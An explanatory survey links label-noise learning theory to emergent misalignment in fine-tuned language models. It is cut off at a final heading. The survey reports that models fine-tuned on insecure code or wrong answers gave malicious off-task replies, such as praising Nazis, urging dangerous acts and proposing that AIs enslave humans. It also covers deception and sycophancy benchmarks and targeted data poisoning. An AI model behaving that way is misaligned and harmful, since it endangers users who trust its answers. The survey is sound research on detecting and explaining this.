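# What noisy-label theory predicts about the side effects of fine-tuning generative models

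## Wrong labels, fine-tuning and off-task behaviour: the background

In machine learning, a label is the answer that comes with a training example, and a noisy label is one that differs from the correct answer. Learning theorists have studied label noise since the 1980s, because the people and programs that produce labels make mistakes. Developers who fine-tune a language model, training it further on example prompts and answers, may also include wrong answers, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have known since 2025 that these answers can harm the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write unsafe computer code can also give malicious replies to questions about boredom or money.

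### Labels and the ways they go wrong

Suppose a programmer wants software that tells cats, dogs and rabbits apart, and pays a worker to label each of 1,000 photographs with the animal's name. If the worker gets 200 labels wrong, the noise rate is 20%. The software trains on all 1,000 photographs and their labels, with nothing to mark the wrong ones.

In fine-tuning, a prompt takes the place of the photograph and a written answer takes the place of the name. If the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?", the target answer "80 °C" is also a noisy label. But while each photograph has exactly two wrong labels, a question has endless wrong answers, which can differ in tone and apparent purpose as well as in content. The answer "80 °C" looks like a slip, whereas advice to test boiling water by hand could seem intended to cause harm.

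Theorists classify label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. In the table, η is the noise rate and K is the number of possible labels.

| Kind of noise | What the error depends on | Case with photographs | Case in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Chance alone: each wrong label has probability η/(K−1) | At a 20% rate, a cat photograph says "dog" with probability 10% and "rabbit" with probability 10% | One multiple-choice item in five has a randomly chosen wrong letter |
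| Class-conditional | The true label | The worker writes "rabbit" under 30% of the cats but always gets dogs right | Some true "no" answers become "yes", never the reverse |
| Instance-dependent | The particular input | Blurred photographs have wrong names more often than sharp ones | Long sums have wrong answers more often than short ones |
| Adversarial | The choice of someone who knows the data and has a limited number of errors to place | A saboteur mislabels the 200 photographs that will do the most harm | An attacker plants wrong answers only in prompts about one company |

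Class-conditional, instance-dependent and adversarial noise are all structured noise, meaning that the errors follow a pattern. Symmetric noise has no exact counterpart in free text, because nobody can spread errors evenly over every possible wrong sentence.

### Supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model its general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts with target answers. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, …, y_T, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

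L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

The sum usually runs over the answer alone. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), for example, leave the user's prompt and all earlier turns of the conversation out of the loss in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is computed the same way whether the answer is right or wrong, but a wrong answer often has a larger loss because a competent model gives it a low probability. The loss is computed only on training examples, but the same parameters also produce the model's answers to other prompts, so fine-tuning can change those answers too.

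Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with W + sBA, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have about 262,000 entries, or 1.6% as many. The scale is commonly α/r, for a chosen constant α and rank r. Domingues and colleagues use α/√r, which at their settings (α = 64, r = 32) is about 11 instead of 2. A low rank limits how complicated the change can be, but the adapter is active on every prompt, so the change is not confined to the trained task.

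### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. The term means broadly harmful or deceptive off-task behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They explain in *Emergent Misalignment* that in earlier work they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code. When they asked that model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". They released the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026.

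The training set pairs 6,000 requests for simple Python programs with code that contains a security flaw. The answers never disclose the flaw. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), a member of the team, describes the user as a novice who might run the code. The team removed comments from the code and screened it for suspicious vocabulary. When a referee suggested that words such as "exploit" and "payload" might drive the effect, the team replied in the *Peer Review File* of the *Nature* article that "exploit" never occurs and that "payload" occurs five times, as part of function calls.

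After training, the team asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, what it would wish for, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Some answers were ordinary, but others praised Nazis, recommended dangerous acts without warning, or proposed that AIs should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the article, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

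The team used two control datasets to test whether any fine-tuning on code would have the same effect. One contains secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but has the user ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either dataset showed almost no misalignment on the same questions. The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model behaved quite differently and still refused most such requests, which is evidence against a referee's view that the training had merely undone the model's habit of refusing.

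Because the teaching set contains the same code, the flaws alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues concluded that the data must implicitly carry malicious intent. A referee suggested more simply that the benign wording of the teaching prompts overrides the generalization. Later evidence complicates both explanations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the teaching set and again found near-zero misalignment on the plain questions. When they wrapped the questions in wording that resembled the training prompts, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both conditions, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching set reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined the misalignment to prompts like those used in training without preventing it.

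A matched control needs the same prompts with correct answers, and neither dataset clearly qualifies. The teaching set changes the prompts and keeps the answers. Accounts of the secure set conflict. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as answering the same prompts as the insecure set, while Domingues and colleagues report that the two sets share less than 5% of their prompts. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built matched controls for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated both secure and insecure answers to the original coding prompts. They also generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and training on the correct ones did not. These incorrect answers are also closer to ordinary noisy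 labels than insecure code is, because code with a security hole may still do what the user asked.

The effect can occur without safety training. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. When the prompt format named the speakers "User" and "Assistant", the base model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after training on secure code. With two neutral speaker names, the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%. Evans cautions that base models answer with code unless the question is framed as a coding task, so tests on them resemble the training data more than the plain questions do.

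### Measuring off-task behaviour

Experimenters usually put a fixed set of questions to the fine-tuned model and sample many answers to each. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. The experimenters discard answers that score 50 or less for coherence, so that incoherent answers are not counted as misaligned, and report the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment. Ideally, they do the same with a matched control. Conventions vary between studies. Wang and colleagues, for example, use 44 questions, resample incoherent answers, and do not count a wish for more power as misaligned unless the answer is also malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical.

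The choice of questions affects the result a good deal. Betley and colleagues used eight main questions and 48 more that they had preregistered (fixed in advance). Rates were lower on the preregistered set, and a referee noted that they were around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The team replied that GPT-4.1 scored much higher, and that they aimed to show that the effect exists, not to quantify it exactly. That is a reasonable defence of an existence claim, but it gives less support for comparing two noise rates or two kinds of error, because those comparisons depend on the size of the effect.

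Measured misalignment rates also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and threshold rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies' rates can therefore differ by several percentage points because of scoring alone.

A judge may also mistake other faults for misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary datasets such as fiction, database queries and customer support. The standard judge marked answers as misaligned because they were written as database code, or because the style of the fiction had carried over into replies to serious questions. In another case, the model assured a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The advice is dangerous,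 but Hao and Andrews attribute it to lost or missing knowledge. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to discount habits carried over from that data, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can produce some misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. For a dataset of toilet humour, the figure was 4.5%. A misalignment rate of about 5% after training on wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that the misalignment arose because the answers were wrong.

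### The EMERGE benchmark

Domingues and colleagues designed EMERGE to address all of these faults. It replaces the short question list with 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each fine-tuned model, the benchmark drops items that share a subject with the training data. Two judge models from different families apply a separate rubric to each behaviour, and three further tests measure general capability. Twelve of the thirteen training sets have a matched control.

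EMERGE reports a change from the original model, not a raw rate. If a behaviour occurs at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 60% gives 0.2, while a rise from 0% to 10% gives 0.1. The adjustment makes behaviours with different starting points comparable, but it also enlarges changes in behaviours that were already common. This mainly affects deception, which had starting rates between 46% and 70%.

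Across eight open-weight models, average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, while the matched controls stayed near zero. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of capability, so part of its score may reflect damage rather than a change in disposition. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability but scored only 0.217, which suggests that damage alone does not produce the effect. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero because LoRA had less effect on it, since the adapters modified the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

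Averaged over the eight models fine-tuned on the insecure-code data, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions was 0.00, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on EMERGE's scale. The 20% rate from GPT-4o evidently depends on the model, and probably on the training settings, as well as on the dataset. The eight-question rate correlates strongly with the overall size of the change (a rank correlation of 0.84) but is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and they checked the judges against ratings from only one person.

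### Where the older theory stops

The classical theory of label noise concerns a single task. It assumes that some of the training labels are wrong, and its theorems bound the learner's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. In the photograph example, this is how often the software misnames animals after training on data with 200 wrong names. In the insecure-code experiment, it is how often the model writes insecure code. That rate was more than 80%, which is unsurprising because every training example contained insecure code.

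The other figure is the surprising one, because the questions about money and dinner guests lie outside the training distribution and the fine-tuning data contained no labels for them, right or wrong. Can a theory of errors on the trained task predict anything about what a model does outside that task, or is a different kind of explanation needed?

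## Theorems on how much noise, and of what kind, a learner survives

### Random flips and their price in data

In the simplest model of label noise, errors occur at random. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveller and labels each one "smuggler" or "innocent". Some labels are wrong, because a search misses a hidden stash or because somebody has slipped contraband into an innocent traveller's bag. The paper assumes that each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they fit the opposite rule better than the true one.

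The official has a list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, and adopts whichever disagrees with the fewest labels. To see why this works, take a rule with true error rate d. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Together these make

disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)d

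Disagreement rises with d as long as η is below one half, so the noise keeps the rules in the same order but narrows the gaps between them. Without noise, the correct rule disagrees with none of the labels and a rule with 20% error disagrees with 20% of them. At 40% noise, the figures are 40% and 44%. The gap is now a fifth as large, and because the sampling error of a proportion falls only with the square root of the sample size, the official needs 25 times as many travellers to detect it.

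Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the field, states the resulting theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule errs on less than a share ε of new travellers if the number of examples is at least

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of a rule that is right 80% of the time, so δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.2. With a list of 1,000 rules, the requirement grows as follows.

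| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Searches that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
| 25% | 4 | 2,303 |
| 40% | 25 | 14,392 |
| 45% | 100 | 57,565 |

The factor also gives the worth of a fixed dataset. Under this bound, 6,000 labels at 40% noise are worth 240 clean ones.

The absolute numbers do not transfer to fine-tuning, because they depend on N. A rank-32 adapter for one large weight matrix has about 262,000 entries. At 16 bits each, they have about 2 to the power of 4.2 million possible settings. If each setting counts as a rule, the bound requires about 145 million examples at the official's ε and δ, even with almost no noise. Fine-tuning often works with a few thousand. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is more likely to carry over, because it reflects how noise shrinks the gap between good and bad rules and does not depend on the number of rules.

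Angluin and Laird also proved that the learner need not know the noise rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so with enough data, the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules approximates η. This method doesn't work for a large neural network, because the network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

Finding the best rule can take a long time even with enough data. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard even for rules that merely require certain features to be present together. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) gives a general way round this for many problems. Its learner uses estimates of proportions, such as the share of travellers who are both nervous and smuggling, instead of single examples. If a share a of travellers is nervous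 and a share b is nervous and smuggling, data with labels randomly flipped at rate η will show ηa + (1 − 2η)b in place of b. The learner can measure a without using any labels, so it can solve for b. For example, if 20% of travellers are nervous and 5% are nervous smugglers, the data will show 7% at a noise rate of 20%, and (0.07 − 0.04)/0.6 recovers the 5%. Kearns proved that any class of rules an algorithm can learn efficiently from such proportions is also efficiently learnable under random flips. Parity rules, which depend on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd, are the notable exception. They are easy to learn from clean labels, but Diochnos notes that several cryptographic schemes rely on the belief that they are hard to learn from noisy ones. Each fine-tuning update also averages over a batch of examples, but the standard procedure does not subtract the noise.

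### Errors that an adversary places

The limits are much lower when an adversary chooses the errors. In the malicious noise model, the adversary controls each example with probability η and may replace the input as well as the label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error of 10%, the limit on η is 9.1%, and for a target of 1% it is 0.99%.

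The proof needs only two kinds of traveller. Suppose that tourists make up a share 1 − ε of arrivals and sailors the remaining ε, and that two candidate rules agree about tourists but disagree about sailors. With probability η, the adversary chooses the arrival, and it always presents a sailor with the false label. The official therefore sees a correctly labelled sailor with probability (1 − η)ε and a falsely labelled one with probability η. These probabilities are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), so sailors appear equally often with each label whichever rule is true. More data then cannot help the official tell which rule is true, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of ε.

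This adversary is strong because it controls the inputs and can produce as many sailors as it likes. An adversary that can change only the label, and only on randomly selected examples, does no more harm than random flips. Given enough data, the learner can still learn at any noise rate below one half, because any label the adversary leaves alone is correct, and a correct label can never help a bad rule against the true one.

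An attacker who can choose which examples to mislabel is far more dangerous, and Diochnos classes this kind of attack as poisoning rather than noise. The attacker picks a region that holds a share ε of the inputs and mislabels just over half of the examples in it. If the learner can treat that region separately from the rest, it will adopt the wrong label throughout. This requires mislabeling little more than ε/2 of the dataset, so errors in slightly over 5% of the labels can make a model wrong on 10% of inputs. The overall noise rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong when errors cluster. An experimenter who puts wrong answers only in the medical part of a fine-tuning set has the same power as this attacker.

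### Ten labels and 60% noise

With more than two labels, a learner can survive symmetric noise well above one half. Let K be the number of labels and pᵢ the probability that label i is correct for a given input. The training data show label i if it was correct and survived, or if another label was correct and turned into i. The probability of seeing it is

qᵢ = (1 − η)pᵢ + [η/(K − 1)](1 − pᵢ) = η/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]pᵢ

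The noise multiplies every pᵢ by the same factor and then adds the same constant. When η is below 1 − 1/K, the factor is positive, so the label with the largest pᵢ also has the largest qᵢ. The best possible classifier chooses this label for every input, so it is the same for noisy and clean data. The limit on η is 50% with two labels, as before, and 90% with ten.

Suppose a classifier is trained to read handwritten digits, and 60% of the training labels for each digit are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, an image of a 3 is labeled "3" with probability 40% and each of the nine other digits with probability 6.7%, so the right label is still by far the most likely. If every mislabeled 3 is labeled "8", then "8" has probability 60%, and the best classifier for the noisy data reads every 3 as an 8. If the same errors are split equally between "8" and "5", each has probability 30%, and the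 right label is again the most likely.

Learning therefore depends on whether any single wrong label becomes more common than the right one. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, impose the same condition in their theorem on class-conditional noise, which requires that a label be more likely to stay correct than to change to any particular wrong label. They also assume that some model in the class achieves zero loss on clean data, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

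### Why cross-entropy lacks the guarantee

The best classifier for noisy data may be the right one, but training does not always find it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for fine-tuning, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the qᵢ. Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent these probabilities for every input, training therefore ends with the right label as the most probable. This is not guaranteed for less flexible models. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which even mild symmetric noise made linear models perform about as poorly as random guessing.

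A decomposition by Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, helps to explain the difference. Let z₁, …, z_K be the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and z̄ their mean. The cross-entropy loss for label y is then

−log p_y = (z̄ − z_y) + (log Σ exp z_k − z̄)

The part z̄ − z_y rewards a high score for the given label and sums to zero over all K labels. The remaining part is the same for every label and penalizes confidence, since it is smallest when all scores are equal. Symmetric noise multiplies the average reward by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) and does not change the penalty. In the digit example, the reward falls to a third. A flexible model can respond by becoming less confident about each image. A limited model cannot adjust its scores for each image separately, so it may reach a lower loss by giving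 the wrong label the highest score on some images.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem with what they call symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if its values over all K labels add up to a constant C, whatever the model predicts. If R is a model's expected loss on clean labels, its expected loss under symmetric noise is

(1 − η)R + [η/(K − 1)](C − R) = ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]R

A loss is symmetric if its values over all K labels add up to the same total for every prediction. With such a loss and noise below the limit of 1 − 1/K, the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss, however limited the class of models. The mean absolute error, 2 − 2p_y, is symmetric. With three labels, its values add up to 4 for both the prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and equal probabilities. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its values for the same two predictions add up to about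 4.8 and 3.3.

Ghosh and colleagues tested both losses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 60% symmetric noise, as in the worked example above. The network trained with mean absolute error classified 98% of clean test images correctly, compared with 59% for the one trained with cross-entropy. Without noise, both scored about 99%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same noise reduced accuracy from 78% to 53% with mean absolute error and to 31% with cross-entropy.

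Neither theorem fully describes these results. With unlimited data, cross-entropy should have ranked the right digit highest, but *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains how a model trained on a finite set ends up memorizing the wrong labels. The symmetric loss lost 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 because its guarantee concerns the lowest expected loss, which a real training run may not reach. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that mean absolute error trains slowly and tends to underfit. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the only convex symmetric loss is the reward part of cross-entropy on its own. Convexity makes a loss easier to optimize.

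### Correcting for a known pattern

If the errors depend on the true label and a developer knows how, the developer can correct for them. The tool is a noise transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that true label i appears as label j. For the worker who writes "rabbit" under 30% of the cats and makes no other mistakes, the matrix is:

| True animal | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "rabbit" |
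|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) showed for two labels how to build an unbiased loss, meaning one whose average over the noisy labels equals the original loss on clean labels. Patrini and colleagues extended the method to any number of labels by multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of T. For the worker's photographs, the label "cat" then costs 1.43 × loss(cat) − 0.43 × loss(rabbit), and the other two labels cost the same as before. A true cat has the label "cat" 70% of the time and "rabbit" 30% of the time, so its average cost is

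0.7 × [1.43 × loss(cat) − 0.43 × loss(rabbit)] + 0.3 × loss(rabbit) = loss(cat)

Patrini and colleagues also proposed a "forward" correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. If the model assigns a photograph a 100% probability of being a cat, T converts this to 70% "cat" and 30% "rabbit" before it is compared with the label. The model can then fit the false rabbit labels without learning to call cats rabbits. The forward version performed better in their experiments, and the main obstacle was estimating T. Their estimator needs some photographs that belong to one class beyond doubt and a network that predicts the noisy labels accurately.

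A developer could use these methods on multiple-choice data, or on preference data, where each label records which of two answers someone preferred. For free text, the matrix would need a row and a column for every possible answer. Standard supervised fine-tuning does not make this kind of correction.

### Choosing a label and sampling an answer

A classifier normally outputs the label with the highest probability. A chat model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, which weakens the protection that the theorems offer. Patrini and colleagues observe that a network trained without correction learns to predict the noisy labels. In the digit example, such a network gives the right label a probability of 40% and the wrong labels a combined 60%. If it samples its output, it will be wrong about 60% of the time, whether the errors are spread across the wrong labels or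 all fall on one.

Many systems fall between these extremes because they sample at a reduced temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. The table gives the error rates for an image of a 3.

| Where the 60% of errors go | Always choosing the top label | Sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
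|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to nine rivals | 0% wrong | 60% wrong | 20% wrong |
| All to one rival | 100% wrong | 60% wrong | 69% wrong |

These figures assume that the model has fitted the noisy distribution exactly. A pretrained model already has a strong tendency to give the right answer, and a short fine-tuning run may move it only part of the way toward that distribution.

In free text, it is also harder to say whether errors are scattered. Suppose 40% of the target answers to the question about boiling water are "100 °C", and the other 60% begin with "Roughly" and then give one of many wrong temperatures. Each complete wrong answer is rarer than the right one, but "Roughly" is the most likely first token, so a model that always picks the most likely token will always answer incorrectly.

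Wrong answers can share a purpose as well as an opening word. A thousand pieces of bad medical advice may name different drugs and doses, yet all of them would injure the patient. These errors are spread over many wrong labels if answers are grouped by wording, but all fall under one if answers are grouped by their effect on the patient. The theorems take the list of possible labels as given, so they cannot determine which grouping a language model will generalize from. For off-task behaviour, the grouping may matter more than the noise rate, because a disposition to harm the user has a bearing on a question about dinner guests, while a wrong dose does not.

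### Wrong answers written by a model

It is easy to get wrong answers by telling a language model to write them, but the resulting noise depends on the input. The model will write a believable temperature when told to give a wrong boiling point, and it may well give the common misconception when the question is one that people often get wrong. A single transition matrix cannot describe this noise, because each prompt would need its own.

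The noise is also one-sided, because the instruction turns right answers into wrong ones and never the reverse. With two labels, one-sided noise can do little harm. According to Diochnos, theorists typically require only that the two flip rates add up to less than one, so if one rate is zero, the other can approach 100%. But the learner can tolerate this much noise because the data also contain inputs from the unaffected class for comparison. When an experimenter sorts answers only into "right" and "wrong", every prompt calls for a right answer, so there is no unaffected class.

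Input-dependent noise has the weakest guarantees of any kind of random noise, and Patrini and colleagues remark that little is known about it. The most studied version, Massart noise, lets the probability of a wrong label (the flip rate) vary from input to input but keeps it below one half everywhere. A fine-tuning set that consists entirely of wrong answers breaks this condition on every prompt. A set with 25% wrong answers satisfies it if the experimenter chooses at random which prompts get them, but not if they all concern one subject, where the flip rate is then 100%. Even when the condition holds, the guarantees can be modest. Diochnos describes an efficient algorithm for learning linear rules as a breakthrough. Its error against the noisy labels is guaranteed to be at most slightly above the highest flip rate, which is a weaker guarantee than a small error against the true labels.

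Ghosh and colleagues give a bound for symmetric losses when the noise rate varies between inputs. If there are K labels, the best achievable clean loss is ρ and the highest noise rate is η_max, then the model that minimizes the noisy loss has a clean loss of at most ρ/[1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)]. With ten labels and a highest rate of 60%, the bound is 3ρ. It still requires the errors on each input to spread evenly over the wrong labels, and plausible mistakes do not. The Kearns–Li limit does not show how much damage such mistakes do, because it assumes an adversary who selects errors to defeat the learner. A model told to be wrong does not select errors for that purpose, so the damage could be far smaller than the worst case.

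### Prompts outside the training distribution

Every theorem above applies only to the training distribution. Diochnos calls this a typical assumption and usually a crucial one for rigorous results. Angluin and Laird accept the limit in their own example, where the official's rule "might not apply to customs traffic elsewhere in the country". The corrected and symmetric losses have the same limit, because they deal with noise in the labels and don't change how the inputs are chosen.

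Two fine-tuned models could write identical code for every request of the kind in the training set, while one answers questions about money sensibly and the other recommends fraud. Because questions about money have probability zero under the training distribution, both models have the same error in every theorem above. The theory therefore neither predicts emergent misalignment nor rules it out.

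In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) studied classifiers that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They proved that, with enough noisy data, at least a quarter of inputs have a misclassified point within a small distance ρ, even if the classifier is accurate on unaltered inputs. This happens because a large enough dataset places a mislabelled example near most inputs. The proof requires an impossibly large image dataset, but experiments have found a strong effect with as few as 50,000 images, so other properties of networks must contribute.

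On this measure, evenly scattered noise is nearly as harmful as the worst possible choice of errors at the same rate, given slightly more data and a slightly larger distance. In experiments, human labellers' mistakes did less harm than scattered ones, which reverses the usual order, in which scattered errors are the mildest kind. The ranking therefore depends on which behaviour is measured, and one based on the trained task may not hold for off-task behaviour. Paleka and Sanyal's result also covers only inputs close to the training data, so for a model trained on requests for code, it does not cover a question about dinner guests.

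### Predictions for fine-tuning

The theorems' firmest predictions concern how the amount of noise affects the trained task. If a model fits its fine-tuning data fully and samples at temperature 1, its share of wrong answers should match the noise rate. Shorter training should produce fewer wrong answers. If the model always gives its most likely answer, errors should stay rare until one wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, then rise abruptly. This should happen near 50% noise when the wrong answers agree, and at a much higher noise rate when they are scattered.

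Diluting wrong answers with correct ones should help more when the noise rate is high. Reducing the rate from 45% to 40% cuts the data required to a quarter, whereas reducing it from 10% to 5% saves only about a fifth. If a few per cent of wrong answers seriously damage the trained task, or if many correct examples fail to repair that damage, random-flip theory is the wrong model for fine-tuning.

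When a model gives its most likely answer, consistent errors should do more harm than scattered errors at the same rate. This difference should disappear when the model samples at temperature 1. Even if the overall noise rate is low, errors confined to one recognizable type of prompt should heavily affect that type and leave the rest of the task almost untouched.

Any prediction about off-task behaviour requires an extra assumption. The simplest is that the model learns how often to be harmful and applies that rate to every prompt. The insecure-code experiment suggests that the transfer is incomplete, because GPT-4o gave misaligned answers far less often than it wrote insecure code. On this assumption, a training set with 25% harmful answers should produce misaligned answers to unrelated questions at most about 25% of the time, and innocent-looking slips should produce almost none at any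 noise rate.

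## Theory and classifier experiments on when noise is memorized

The theorems on noise rates cover the rule a learner ends up with but not the order in which a network fits its training examples. This order determines what a model does if training stops partway. Most of the evidence on it comes from image classifiers.

### Random labels and the order of learning

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks on the result. An Inception network fitted 100% of the random labels but classified only 9.8% of test images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also fitted 100% of the training set and classified about 86% of test images correctly. The team used the same training settings for both, and training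 on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that random labels should have caused a high training error if networks could represent only simple rules. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs with d features each. For 50,000 small colour photographs, that is about 103,000 parameters, and their Inception network had 1.6 million. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

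In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell. They also trained a network 100 times from different starting points, for one pass through the data each time. With real data, it classified many images correctly almost every time and others almost never. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn patterns that many examples share and only later memorize the rest. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

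### Shared pushes and lone pushes

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, explain this order by how gradient descent averages over examples. At each step, every example pushes the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss. The weights move by the average push, so pushes in the same direction from many examples add up.

They illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature that all four share and one private feature that no other example has. Each example changes the shared weight and its own private weight by the same amount, so the shared weight moves four times as far as any private one. Without the shared feature, the model can still fit all four examples through their private weights, but it learns nothing that applies to a fifth.

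The same arithmetic applies to wrong labels. Suppose there are ten such examples whose correct label is 1, but two are mislabeled −1. In the first step, eight examples push the shared weight up and two push it down, while only one example pushes each private weight. The table shows the model's outputs as it trains on squared error with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training steps | Correctly labelled examples (label 1) | Mislabelled examples (label −1) | New example (right answer 1) |
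|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.95 | −0.79 | 0.55 |
| Fully trained | 1 | −1 | 0.55 |

For the first few dozen steps, the model correctly gives even the mislabelled examples a positive output. It then memorizes their wrong labels through the weights on their private features. This does not worsen its output for a new example, because a new example lacks those features.

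This order depends on the wrong labels having nothing in common. If the two mislabelled examples also shared a feature with each other, its weight would receive two pushes instead of one, and the model's output for any new example with that feature would carry part of the error. With hundreds of such examples, the model would learn the error as quickly as it learns a rule.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave each handwritten digit in MNIST a label chosen uniformly at random from the nine wrong ones. The trained network was right on only 0.5% of test digits, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned to recognize the digits and avoid the right answer. The rule "not the true digit" fits every training example, so a network can learn it without memorizing anything.

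### A theorem on early stopping

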